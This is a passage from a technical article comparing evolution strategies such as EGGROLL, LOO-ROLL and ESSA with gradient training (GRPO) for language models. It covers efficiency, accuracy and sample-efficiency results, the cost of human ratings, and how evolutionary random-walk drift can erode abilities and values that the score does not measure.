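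LoRA saves most of the same memory while still using gradients. A typical LoRA adapter for a model of this size has about five million trainable numbers, so its gradients, averages and precise copies take up only about 80 megabytes. Most of the remaining difference comes from the intermediate results, which LoRA training still has to store.

### Sending seeds instead of gradients

When many GPUs train one model, each computes a gradient from its share of the answers, and the GPUs then average these gradients. With the standard averaging procedure, each GPU sends nearly twice as much data as the gradient contains, or about 28 gigabytes here.

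In an evolution strategy, the GPUs need to share only seeds and scores, because each GPU can recreate all the noise from the seeds, calculate the same update and apply it to its own copy of the parent. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses four bytes for each seed and four for each score, so 32 offspring require 256 bytes. Sarkar and colleagues compress the scores further by creating offspring in pairs with opposite noise and recording only which of the two did better, or that they tied. Five such results have 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte, which has 256 values. The results for a population of a million then take up about 105 kilobytes, however large the model is.

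This reduces the data sent by a factor of about a hundred million in our example, but the time saved depends on the network. A data-centre link that carries 50 gigabytes per second can send 28 gigabytes in about half a second, which is a small part of an update that lasts minutes. A one-gigabit internet connection would need nearly four minutes. The saving matters most when the machines are far apart or poorly connected. For standard Transformer models, Sarkar and colleagues have one GPU calculate the update and send all the new parameters to the others, so they don't get this saving.

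### EGGROLL and the cost of noise

Giving each offspring its own noise can also make GPUs inefficient. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it works efficiently only if it uses each fetched number many times. Normal use of a language model allows this, because the GPU fetches a matrix of parameters once and applies it to hundreds of inputs. If each input goes to a different offspring, every input needs its own matrix, so the GPU performs less than one operation per byte and spends almost all its time waiting for data.

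One remedy is to give each offspring hundreds of problems, so that the GPU can reuse that offspring's parameters. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that each offspring needs at least 324 inputs for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns. This helps explain why Qiu and colleagues used a small population and had each offspring produce many answers.

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced, makes the noise itself cheaper. It replaces the full noise matrix E with a product of two thin ones:

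E = (1/√r) × ABᵀ

Here A and B have only r columns each, and r, called the rank, can be as low as 1. With rank one, A and B are two lists of random numbers, and each entry of E is one number from A times one from B. If A is (1, 2) and B is (3, −1), the rows of E are (3, −1) and (6, −2). A full noise matrix with 8,192 rows and columns contains about 67 million numbers, but a rank-one version needs only two lists of 8,192.

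The GPU never has to build the full matrix. If M is the parent's matrix and u is an input, the offspring's output is

(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) × A(Bᵀu)

All the offspring share M, so the GPU can calculate the first term for all of them in one efficient operation. When the rank is one, the GPU calculates the second term by multiplying B and u to get a single number, then scaling A by that number. For a matrix of width 8,192, the second term adds about 0.03 per cent to the arithmetic. A batch of 352 inputs is enough to keep the GPU busy, even if every input belongs to a different offspring.

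Each offspring differs from its parent by only a rank-one change to each matrix, but the update adds up the changes from many offspring, so its rank can be much higher. Adding thousands of rank-one matrices generally gives a matrix of full rank, and Sarkar and colleagues used enough offspring for this in all their main experiments. With only thirty offspring, the update to each matrix would have a rank of at most thirty.

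Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL processes inputs at up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the model without training, and over a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy with a large population. They measured the 91 per cent on a single layer of width 8,192, using noise generated beforehand. Generating the noise during the run slows it down. The measurement shows that separate noise for every input need not slow a GPU much, but it doesn't give the speed of a complete training run, which also has to score answers and apply updates.

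### What rank-one noise does to the update

When the score is linear near the parent, rank-one noise gives estimates almost as accurate as full noise does, even though it covers a tiny part of the space of possible matrices. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that, under this condition, the error variance of an update based on full noise is proportional to mn + 1, where m and n are the matrix's dimensions. Noise of rank r adds 2(m + n + 1)/r to that figure. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, mn + 1 is about 16.8 million and the rank-one addition is about 16,000, so rank-one noise raises the error variance by only 0.098 per cent.

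A second problem remains even with an unlimited population. Full normal noise has no preferred direction, so its average update follows the slope of the smoothed score. Products of random lists don't have this symmetry. Kaya and Hashemi prove that the average EGGROLL update can therefore point somewhat away from the slope, and that it may not be the slope of any score. They construct a small example in which rank-one updates push the parent off a peak even when it starts exactly there, while rank-two updates move it toward the same peak.

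Their example uses a noise scale σ of 1 and a score that oscillates over about the same distance. If the score is quadratic, so that its slope changes at a constant rate, the error is zero for any rank r. For other smooth scores and small noise, the leading error is proportional to σ²/r. Sarkar and colleagues used σ = 0.001 with Transformers, which makes σ² one millionth. This is reassuring but does not guarantee a small error, because the noise changes millions of parameters at once. In a matrix of width 4,096, the total displacement is still about 4. The example proves that rank-one noise can mislead the search, but the successful training runs suggest that it rarely misleads it badly in practice.

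Kaya and Hashemi also reduced the computation EGGROLL needs. The original method tests each noise matrix on a pair of offspring with opposite noise. Comparing their scores cancels anything that affects both equally, such as a difficult set of problems. Their version, LOO-ROLL (for "leave one out"), tests each noise matrix only once and compares its score with the average of all the other offspring. In the earlier example with scores of 47, 41, 39 and 33, the other three offspring average 37.7, so the first offspring's weight is 47 minus 37.7, or 9.3.

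The average update stays the same, but the same number of tests now covers twice as many directions. In the matrices of Transformer models, this halved the mean squared error of the estimate. Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL with EGGROLL for equal training time in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. LOO-ROLL did significantly better in eleven settings, nine of which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was never significantly worse. These results show that LOO-ROLL makes evolution strategies more efficient than EGGROLL does, but not that they are more efficient than gradient training.

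### ESSA searches 1,800 numbers

The method that Korotyshova and colleagues propose, ESSA (Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment), searches far fewer numbers. It begins with ordinary gradient training, using supervised fine-tuning to produce a LoRA adapter. Here the adapter consists of pairs of small matrices in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix into directions and a strength for each direction, called a singular value. ESSA keeps the directions fixed and searches only the strengths.

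Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, has 28 layers with four adapted matrices each. Supervised fine-tuning first trains two LoRA factors for each matrix, and the search then adjusts only the strengths within those factors. At rank 8, each factor has eight strengths, so the search covers 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 numbers.

The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws candidates from a normal distribution and moves its centre towards those that rank highest. It also learns which combinations of changes tend to help, and stretches or shrinks the distribution to match. This requires a table with an entry for every pair of searched numbers. For 1,792 numbers, the table has about three million entries, but for seven billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹, which no computer could store.

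The small number of dimensions makes CMA-ES possible, but the method does not depend on CMA-ES. When Korotyshova and colleagues used a plain evolution strategy in the same space instead, the final accuracy was at least as good, although CMA-ES improved faster at first. When they replaced the directions from supervised fine-tuning with random ones, the model still gained 4.6 percentage points on GSM8K, compared with 6.1 with the original directions. The starting model and the small search space therefore seem to matter more than the particular directions.

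Because ESSA doesn't need backpropagation, it can use parameters rounded to four bits. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up 36 gigabytes instead of 144 and fits on one GPU, whereas the gradient method in the same comparison needed four GPUs for each copy. On a 32-billion-parameter model, rounding lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. But gradient methods can also train a LoRA adapter on top of four-bit parameters, so part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline.

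### How much time ESSA saves

Korotyshova and colleagues measured how long ESSA and GRPO with LoRA took to reach 83.5 per cent accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show total GPU time, calculated from their timings.

| GPUs | ESSA (minutes) | LoRA-GRPO (minutes) | Ratio | ESSA (GPU-hours) | LoRA-GRPO (GPU-hours) |
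|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 | 394 | 1.9 | 55 | 105 |
| 32 | 111 | 210 | 1.9 | 59 | 112 |
| 64 | 31 | 178 | 5.8 | 33 | 190 |
| 128 | 20 | 153 | 7.8 | 42 | 326 |

The headline result is the 7.8-fold advantage at 128 GPUs. Korotyshova and colleagues also measured where the time went in an average update at that scale:

| Part of the update | ESSA (seconds) | LoRA-GRPO (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
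| Writing answers | 189 | 188 |
| Scoring answers | 1 | 2 |
| Extra forward passes through the earlier and reference models | 0 | 46 |
| Forward and backward passes for the gradient | 0 | 60 |
| Combining gradients and updating the model | 0 | 31 |
| Building candidates and updating the search | 13 | 0 |
| Waiting and coordination | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 236 | 361 |

An ESSA update was only 1.5 times as fast as a LoRA-GRPO update. The rest of ESSA's speed advantage came from needing about 5 updates instead of about 25. Each ESSA update used 32,768 answers, eight times LoRA-GRPO's 4,096, but generating them took the same time because LoRA-GRPO left the GPUs underused. It had only 512 problems per update to divide among 128 GPUs, or four per GPU.

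Korotyshova and colleagues kept the batch size at 512 and did not look for a better one at 128 GPUs. They say the result describes this configuration, not the best that LoRA-GRPO could achieve. A larger batch would probably have made better use of the extra GPUs. In the table, LoRA-GRPO used three times as many GPU-hours with 128 GPUs as with 16, which suggests that the larger cluster was mostly wasted on it. Comparing the run of each method that used the fewest GPU-hours reduces ESSA's advantage to about 3.2 times.

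The number of answers in ESSA's 16-GPU run implies 19 generations, whereas the 128-GPU run took about five. The runs' listed settings are otherwise the same, and adding GPUs should make each generation faster without changing how many the search needs. Some of the apparent benefit of more GPUs therefore probably reflects chance differences in when each run reached the target. At 16 and 32 GPUs, where LoRA-GRPO had enough work to keep the GPUs busy, ESSA was about twice as fast.

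The comparison also assumes that scoring an answer takes little computation. A short program can check a mathematical answer, but deciding whether an answer shows care for someone requires a person or another model. In the 16-GPU runs, ESSA used 622,592 answers and LoRA-GRPO used 204,800. If each LoRA-GRPO answer takes as much computation as six forward passes and each ESSA answer takes one, ESSA needed about half as much arithmetic. If a judge model of the same size also had to read every answer, ESSA would need 87 per cent as much, and with a judge twice as large it would need more than LoRA-GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues warn that a reward model that takes a lot of computation could remove the advantage. In one of their experiments, on following instructions, ESSA used 14 times as many answers as LoRA-GRPO in the same four hours.

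### Training a model from nothing

All these methods start from a pretrained model. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from random parameters, and they chose a design that is hard to train with gradients. The model calculates only with whole numbers, and its parameters range from −127 to 127. Networks normally use separate curved functions, called activation functions, to represent more than straight-line relationships. This model instead relies on results outside the permitted range being cut off at the limit.

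The model has six layers of width 256, or about 4.9 million parameters. It learned to predict text one character at a time from MiniPile, a small public collection of documents. Each update used 100 characters from each of 16 passages. The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, and with the largest population the model reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text. A Transformer with the same depth and width, trained by gradients with the same number of passages per update, reached 3.58.

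Bits per byte measure how uncertain a model is about the next character, so lower is better. A score of 3.40 is equivalent to choosing among 10.6 equally likely characters, and 3.58 to choosing among 12. Neither score is good, because gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, uses only about three bits per byte for English text.

The evolved model gained its small advantage with a run that fitted on one GPU but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The difference in arithmetic was even larger. The run split over a million offspring across 16 passages, so 65,536 offspring processed each passage. Gradient training needs only one forward and one backward pass, which together take as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so the evolution strategy did roughly 22,000 times as much arithmetic for each character of text. The gap in GPU-hours was smaller because whole-number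 arithmetic is fast and because running 16 passages through a tiny Transformer leaves a GPU mostly idle. Training a large model on large batches would keep the GPU busy, and the gap in time would move towards the gap in arithmetic. If gradient training were 22,000 times faster, pretraining that takes it a month would take evolution about 1,800 years on the same machines.

The baseline was also weak, because Sarkar and colleagues trained the Transformer with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which developers normally use for language models, and limited it to 16 passages per update. Outside this experiment, someone with 180 times as much computing power could use it to train on more text or to train a larger model. The result is therefore relevant when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, or when a model has no usable gradient, but it gives no reason to expect evolution strategies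 to replace gradients in pretraining.

A smaller independent test supports the same conclusion. In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) trained a two-layer network, whose artificial neurons either fire or stay silent, to recognise images of handwritten digits. EGGROLL was two to four times as fast per generation as an ordinary evolution strategy. After 100 generations, its best version recognised 79 per cent of the digits, while a method based on approximate gradients reached 94 per cent. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap partly to the short training run their budget allowed.

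### The distance to frontier models

Published post-training experiments use much larger models. Korotyshova and colleagues applied ESSA to a 72-billion-parameter model, but at rank 4 they searched only about 2,600 numbers, and the run lasted 20 generations on eight GPUs. Sarkar and colleagues, like Kaya and Hashemi, added noise to the full matrices of models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest open models now have about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the ESSA model and 70 times as many as the largest EGGROLL models.

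Evolution strategies have an even bigger advantage in memory at that size. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fills the memory of 25 H100s. Full gradient training at 16 bytes per parameter would need 200 H100s before storing any intermediate results. With EGGROLL, thousands of offspring could share those 25 GPUs, because they all use the parent's matrices and need only their own thin lists of noise. An ordinary evolution strategy would have to change the whole two-terabyte model for each offspring in turn, or keep a separate copy for each.

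Many very large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token but not the memory for the parameters. It might also make the search harder, because a little noise in the router could send a token to a different block and change the answer abruptly. Evolution strategies can handle abrupt changes in principle, since they average over them. But all the language models that Sarkar and colleagues and Korotyshova and colleagues trained were dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters in every layer, so their results provide little evidence about how well evolution strategies would work on mixtures of experts.

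Companies that already train trillion-parameter models with reinforcement learning can afford to run them, since that training also requires generating huge numbers of answers. Whether evolutionary search would stay affordable depends on how many offspring and generations it needs at that size. The flat directions that make thirty offspring enough for a seven-billion-parameter model may also exist in a model 140 times larger, but an experiment on 14 billion parameters cannot establish that.

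## How the two methods compare in accuracy and sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is the improvement a method gets from a given number of scored answers. An evolution strategy does less arithmetic per answer than GRPO, but this advantage disappears if it needs many more scored answers to make the same progress. Published results conflict on which method is more sample-efficient, mostly because the teams tuned GRPO differently and used different numbers of scored answers for the two methods.

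### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. Suppose it writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong answer one of −0.58. An evolution strategy calculates its z-scores in the same way, but it compares whole models instead of answers to one prompt.

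Backpropagation then adjusts the parameters so that every token in the correct answers becomes more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely. All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage, whether or not they helped. If both correct answers happen to begin with "Well", GRPO makes "Well" a more likely opening. Over many prompts these effects mostly cancel out, because wrong answers begin with "Well" too.

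GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability the token had when the model generated it. Once this ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving the token's probability further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Many versions also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model.

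If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. This is a serious problem for weak models. A model that solves a puzzle once in a thousand attempts has only a 3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of thirty answers.

### Random answers and random parameters

GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so it makes 500 of them in a 500-token answer and evaluates them all with one score at the end. An evolution strategy like that of Qiu and colleagues uses randomness only once, when it adds noise to the parameters. They argue that this makes learning from long answers more stable. They also argue that it helps weak models, because the noise can produce a model that solves puzzles the original almost never solves, while GRPO can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

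An evolution strategy discards much of the information in the scores. If thirty offspring each attempt 200 problems, they produce 6,000 scores, which the program adds up into one total per offspring. GRPO would keep 6,000 advantages, one for each answer. This suggests GRPO should learn more from the same number of answers.

### Two laboratories, one puzzle

Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 200 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. The evolution strategy used thirty offspring per generation for 500 generations, and every method used the same total number of scored answers. They also tested PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older gradient method that usually trains a second network to predict scores.

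In the first version of the study, from 2025, the evolution strategy did best on all seven models. Average accuracy was 7.7 per cent before training. PPO raised it to 25.6 per cent, GRPO with groups of thirty to 29.1, and the evolution strategy to 44.1. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolution strategy reached 60.5 per cent and GRPO 32.5. The smallest model solved almost nothing before training, 0.5 per cent of problems after GRPO, and 14.4 per cent after the evolution strategy. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched the accuracy of the gradient methods using less than a fifth as many scored answers.

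The last result depends on how well the gradient methods did. A poor GRPO run sets a low target, which the evolution strategy can reach quickly. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* repeated the comparison with the same evolutionary method and a different implementation of GRPO. It again used 200 training examples and thirty answers per prompt. Two of the models appear in both studies:

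| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy, original | Evolution strategy, repeat | GRPO, original | GRPO, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 37.6 |

In the repeat study, GRPO did better than the evolution strategy in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The researchers say the evolution strategy came within three or four percentage points of GRPO. This is roughly true for most of the tests, but with the Llama model on Countdown, the evolution strategy finished 22 points behind.

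Some of the differences between the studies have known causes. The repeat study reports the highest accuracy each run reached on validation problems, whereas Qiu and colleagues report final accuracy on test problems, so the repeat study's figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of both methods. The repeat study also added the formatting that Qwen models expect around a user's message, which improved the evolution strategy's results on Countdown for the Qwen model.

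They also changed the number format from bf16 to fp16, which improved accuracy on some tasks. Both formats use 16 bits, but fp16 represents ordinary parameter values more precisely. With these settings, a typical parameter moves by about 0.00009 per generation. Near a value of 0.05, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding can erase the change. Neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so fp16 preserves more of it.

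The Llama results are easier to interpret because the new formatting made almost no difference there. The two laboratories got similar results with the evolution strategy, 16.8 and 15.2 per cent, but their GRPO results differed by nearly 25 points. The original GRPO run was therefore probably a weak baseline for this model. The same is likely true for the Qwen model, where the laboratories' GRPO results differed by 42 points. When two GRPO runs can differ that much, a 22-point lead over the worse one is weak evidence of which method is better.

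Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each gradient step, and two strengths of the KL penalty, then kept the best of the four combinations. For the evolution strategy, they used the same settings on all seven models. Their GRPO tests included the penalty strength used in the repeat study, so the penalty alone cannot explain the gap. The higher learning rate worked better for four of the seven models, and they tried nothing above it. The repeat study doesn't isolate the cause of the gap, but suggests it could be differences in implementation, settings or evaluation.

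The dispute does support one claim by Qiu and colleagues, that GRPO is sensitive to its settings. A team may need many trial runs to get good results from GRPO, and a comparison that counts only the answers in the final run leaves out those trials.

### Matching GRPO with many more answers

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and a wider range of tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They tried three configurations of the evolution strategy and four learning rates for GRPO.

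| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 generations | Evolution strategy, 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

After 300 generations, the evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on every task, but it had used far more scored answers. GRPO took 80 steps per task, with about 63 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or roughly 40,000 answers. The evolution strategy had 30 offspring per generation, each answering 200 prompts, so 300 generations produced 1.8 million answers, about 45 times as many. Even the 100-generation run used 15 times as many as GRPO. The researchers estimate that the 300-generation run took 11 times as much computation as GRPO.

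Hoy and colleagues report that both methods had converged, so more answers might not have helped GRPO. But they did not compare the methods with equal numbers of answers, so their results show that an evolution strategy can reach high accuracy, but not that it is sample-efficient.

Some of the leads are also small compared with the measurement error. In a separate series of runs, the same model averaged 61.4 per cent on mathematics before training with the evolution strategy and 66.2 per cent before training with GRPO. That difference is almost as large as the evolution strategy's five-point lead on mathematics after training. The series does support Qiu and colleagues' claim that evolution strategies give more consistent results. Across three runs on Countdown, the evolution strategy averaged 74.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7, while GRPO averaged 69.2 with a standard deviation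 of 4.9.

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, their evolution strategy with noise that takes less compute, with GRPO on the same hardware for the same amount of time. EGGROLL did better on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because it avoids backpropagation, it can score many more answers in that time. The comparison is useful to someone with a fixed number of GPUs and a way to score answers automatically, but it doesn't measure how much each method improves the model per answer.

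### Evolution in a small search space

ESSA, which adjusts a few thousand numbers within a LoRA adapter, has the closest result to full gradient training. On GSM8K, Korotyshova and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.867 for ESSA and 0.870 for GRPO adjusting all seven billion parameters. The difference is well within the variation between runs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, ESSA reached only 0.555, compared with 0.692 for full GRPO.

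The IFEval gap probably comes mostly from the restriction to an adapter or from a difference in starting models, so it doesn't show that selection is worse than gradients at teaching a model to follow instructions. Gradient methods limited to LoRA adapters did no better than ESSA. PPO and Online DPO both reached 0.559, and GRPO reached 0.483. All of these methods started from the same fine-tuned model, which scored 0.451, while full GRPO started without that fine-tuning.

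On GSM8K, ESSA beat GRPO with LoRA by 4.4 percentage points, but it used 2.7 times as many answers. Korotyshova and colleagues also compared the methods with smaller adapters and about 200,000 answers per method. ESSA reached 0.853 and GRPO 0.847, effectively a tie. The two comparisons differed in other ways too, but the extra answers may account for some of the 4.4-point lead.

Korotyshova and colleagues also had GRPO adjust only the kind of numbers that ESSA searches. GRPO's best result on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, was 0.510, while ESSA reached 0.723 with fewer numbers to adjust. This is the strongest evidence that evolution can do better than gradients in a very small search space. But the GRPO runs used the highest of the nine learning rates they tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

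The two methods were almost equally accurate on larger models. Korotyshova and colleagues averaged accuracy over six sets of advanced mathematics problems. On a model with 32 billion parameters, ESSA scored 44.0 per cent and GRPO with LoRA scored 42.5 per cent. On a model with 72 billion parameters, they scored 44.7 and 44.5 per cent respectively.

### One good answer or one success in thirty-two

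These comparisons mostly measure how often a single answer is correct. Researchers also use Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. A method can improve the first measure and worsen the second. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.5 per cent. The average single-answer success rate rises from 17.5 to about 45 per cent. But with 32 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 90 to 57 per cent, because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

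GRPO can have this effect because it reinforces successful answers that the model already gives often, which makes less common approaches rarer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* tested whether evolution strategies avoid it. The researchers trained three models on GSM8K and a distilled DeepSeek model on harder mathematics. They matched the total computation by using 32 offspring for the evolution strategy and eight answers per prompt for GRPO. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for the first three models and over four for the DeepSeek model.

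| Model | Single answer (%): before / GRPO / evolution strategy | Pass@32 (%): before / GRPO / evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO had the best single-answer accuracy on all four models, and the evolution strategy had the best Pass@32. But most of the evolution strategy's gains in Pass@32 over the untrained model were small, and it slightly lowered the largest model's single-answer accuracy. That accuracy fell from 91.8 to 91.0 per cent even on GSM8K, the task used for training. So the evolution strategy's main advantage was that it didn't narrow the range of problems the model could solve.

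Training the DeepSeek model with the evolution strategy for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second gave a single-answer accuracy of 52.3 per cent, close to that of GRPO alone. Pass@32 was 79.2, higher than with either method alone.

A wide range of answers is useful in mathematics, where a program can check 32 attempts and keep a correct one. It is much less useful for making a model caring. Someone who tells a model about a bereavement usually reads one reply, so nearly every reply needs to be considerate. A method that preserves rare good answers may also preserve cruel ones.

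### What the tests support

Evolution strategies can reach roughly the same accuracy as gradient training on short tasks that a program can mark. The evidence that they are more sample-efficient is weaker. In comparisons that used equal or nearly equal numbers of scored answers, one laboratory found the evolution strategy far ahead of GRPO, a gradient method, another usually found GRPO slightly ahead, and ESSA tied with GRPO using LoRA. However, another laboratory got much better results from GRPO than the study that reported the large lead. In the other tests where evolution did better, it had usually used several times as many scored answers.

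The models were also small. In these comparisons, the largest model in which an evolution strategy adjusted every parameter had eight billion parameters. Nobody has yet compared the methods on a frontier-size model, or on a long conversation whose effect on a person becomes clear only later.

### When people do the scoring

A program can mark a million Countdown answers with almost no effort, but a person has to read a reply to judge whether it shows care. An evolution strategy with 30 offspring per generation produces 9,000 models to score over 300 generations. If each model answers 200 prompts, as in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, people would have to rate 1.8 million replies. At a minute each, that would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Rating GRPO's 40,000 answers would take about 670 hours, or four months.

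A hundred raters could finish a generation of 6,000 replies in an hour and the whole run in about 38 eight-hour days. But they couldn't rate all the generations at once, because each generation depends on the ratings of the one before. This matters most when the effects of care take time to appear. If raters had to wait a month to find out whether advice had helped someone, 300 generations would take 25 years, while GRPO's 80 steps would take nearly seven.

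Developers usually avoid having people rate every answer by training a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores new answers automatically. Both methods can use the same reward model, so the evolution strategy's extra answers require more computation but no more human work. Korotyshova and colleagues tried this with a reward model for helpful and harmless replies. ESSA achieved a higher reward than GRPO with LoRA, but when GPT-4o compared their replies, it preferred each method's reply 12 per cent of the time and called the other 76 per cent ties. This is the most relevant test for values, and it suggests that the two methods do about equally well when a model supplies the ratings. It does not show whether the reward model had learned what care is. As training changes the model's replies, the reward model has to score replies unlike those that people rated, and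 it may need new human ratings.

A developer who wants people to score every offspring directly could reduce the work by collecting fewer ratings for each one. Suppose people rate kindness from 1 to 10, their ratings of equally kind replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, and true average kindness varies across offspring with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 ratings per offspring, the error in each average is about 0.11, roughly as large as the real differences between offspring. With one rating, the error is 15 times as large as those differences, so the scores are almost entirely noise.

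One rating per offspring could still be enough. If the score changes at a constant rate as the parameters move, the expected progress per generation is proportional to the correlation between measured and true scores. That correlation is about 0.69 with 200 ratings per offspring and 0.07 with one. Using one rating therefore gives about a tenth of the progress per generation with a two-hundredth of the ratings. Ten times as many generations would give about the same total progress with 90,000 ratings instead of 1.8 million.

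Noisy ratings do not make the steps smaller, because the ratings are converted to z-scores, which always have the same spread. Each generation would still move the model just as far in directions that have nothing to do with kindness. According to Hoy and colleagues' analysis, this random movement grows with the square root of the number of generations, so ten times as many generations would move the model about three times as far in those directions.

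## What happens to values that the score does not measure

Any score covers only a few of a model's dispositions. Suppose a developer wants a model to be more considerate towards bereaved people, and scores its replies in conversations with them. The model should also refuse to help a stalker find someone's address, and admit when it doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together. The score doesn't reward either of these dispositions, but both need to remain after training. A developer who has already given a model good values and now wants to improve its mathematics has the same problem with all of those values.

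Off-task drift is change in behaviour that the score does not measure. Every training method causes some, because a model uses the same parameters for many purposes. Evolution strategies have an additional source of drift, because they keep moving the model in directions that do not affect the score.

### A random walk in four billion dimensions

If a direction in parameter space has no effect on the score, the offspring's z-scores are independent of their noise in that direction. The update in that direction therefore adds up N random numbers, each weighted by an unrelated z-score. Each random number has a variance of 1, and the squares of the z-scores always add up to N, so the weighted sum has a variance of N. The update multiplies this sum by α/N, which makes the variance α²/N.

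The next generation uses new noise, so its movement is independent of the previous one and the variances add. After T generations, the variance in this direction is α²T/N. A large model has d directions, almost all of them flat. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the starting point is the sum of the squared movements in all of them:

expected squared distance = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues derived this law and tested it on Qwen3-4B, which has about 4.02 billion parameters. They trained the model on four tasks in turn, for 100 generations each, with a step size of 0.00075 and 30 offspring. For the first task, the formula gives 0.00075² × 4.02 billion × 100 / 30, or about 7,540, and the square root of that is about 87.

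| Generations so far | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula has no constant that researchers could adjust to fit the data. In longer runs of 500 generations, the squared distance grew 3.6 per cent more slowly than predicted in this model and 2.4 per cent faster than predicted in a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network and contain very few parameters, deviated far from the formula's prediction.

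Gradient training has no such random walk, because the gradient is zero in a flat direction. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps. Hoy and colleagues steadily reduced GRPO's learning rate but kept the evolution strategy's step size fixed. This probably explains part of the levelling off, but it hardly explains a gap of nearly a hundredfold.

The update uses no information except the scores. If the scores measure only arithmetic, the weights drift just as fast along a direction that affects the model's honesty but not its arithmetic as along one that affects nothing.

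### What the model loses

Hoy and colleagues also tested abilities outside the four training tasks. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the original model scored 77.5 per cent. With the evolution strategy, its score fell after every task, to 77.0, 76.2, 74.6 and finally 73.8 per cent. With GRPO, it ended at 78.3 per cent. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, the evolution strategy raised the score from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4. The 3.7-point loss on MMLU is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of one or two points there could easily be chance.

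Recently learned skills declined more. Across three runs, the evolution strategy raised accuracy on Countdown to about 75 per cent, but after training on the three other tasks, accuracy averaged 65 per cent and varied widely between runs. With GRPO, accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. On the Llama model, with only one run of each method, Countdown accuracy fell from 37 to 20 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose from 38 to 40 per cent with GRPO. These results matter for care because a care-like drive has to survive later training for other purposes.

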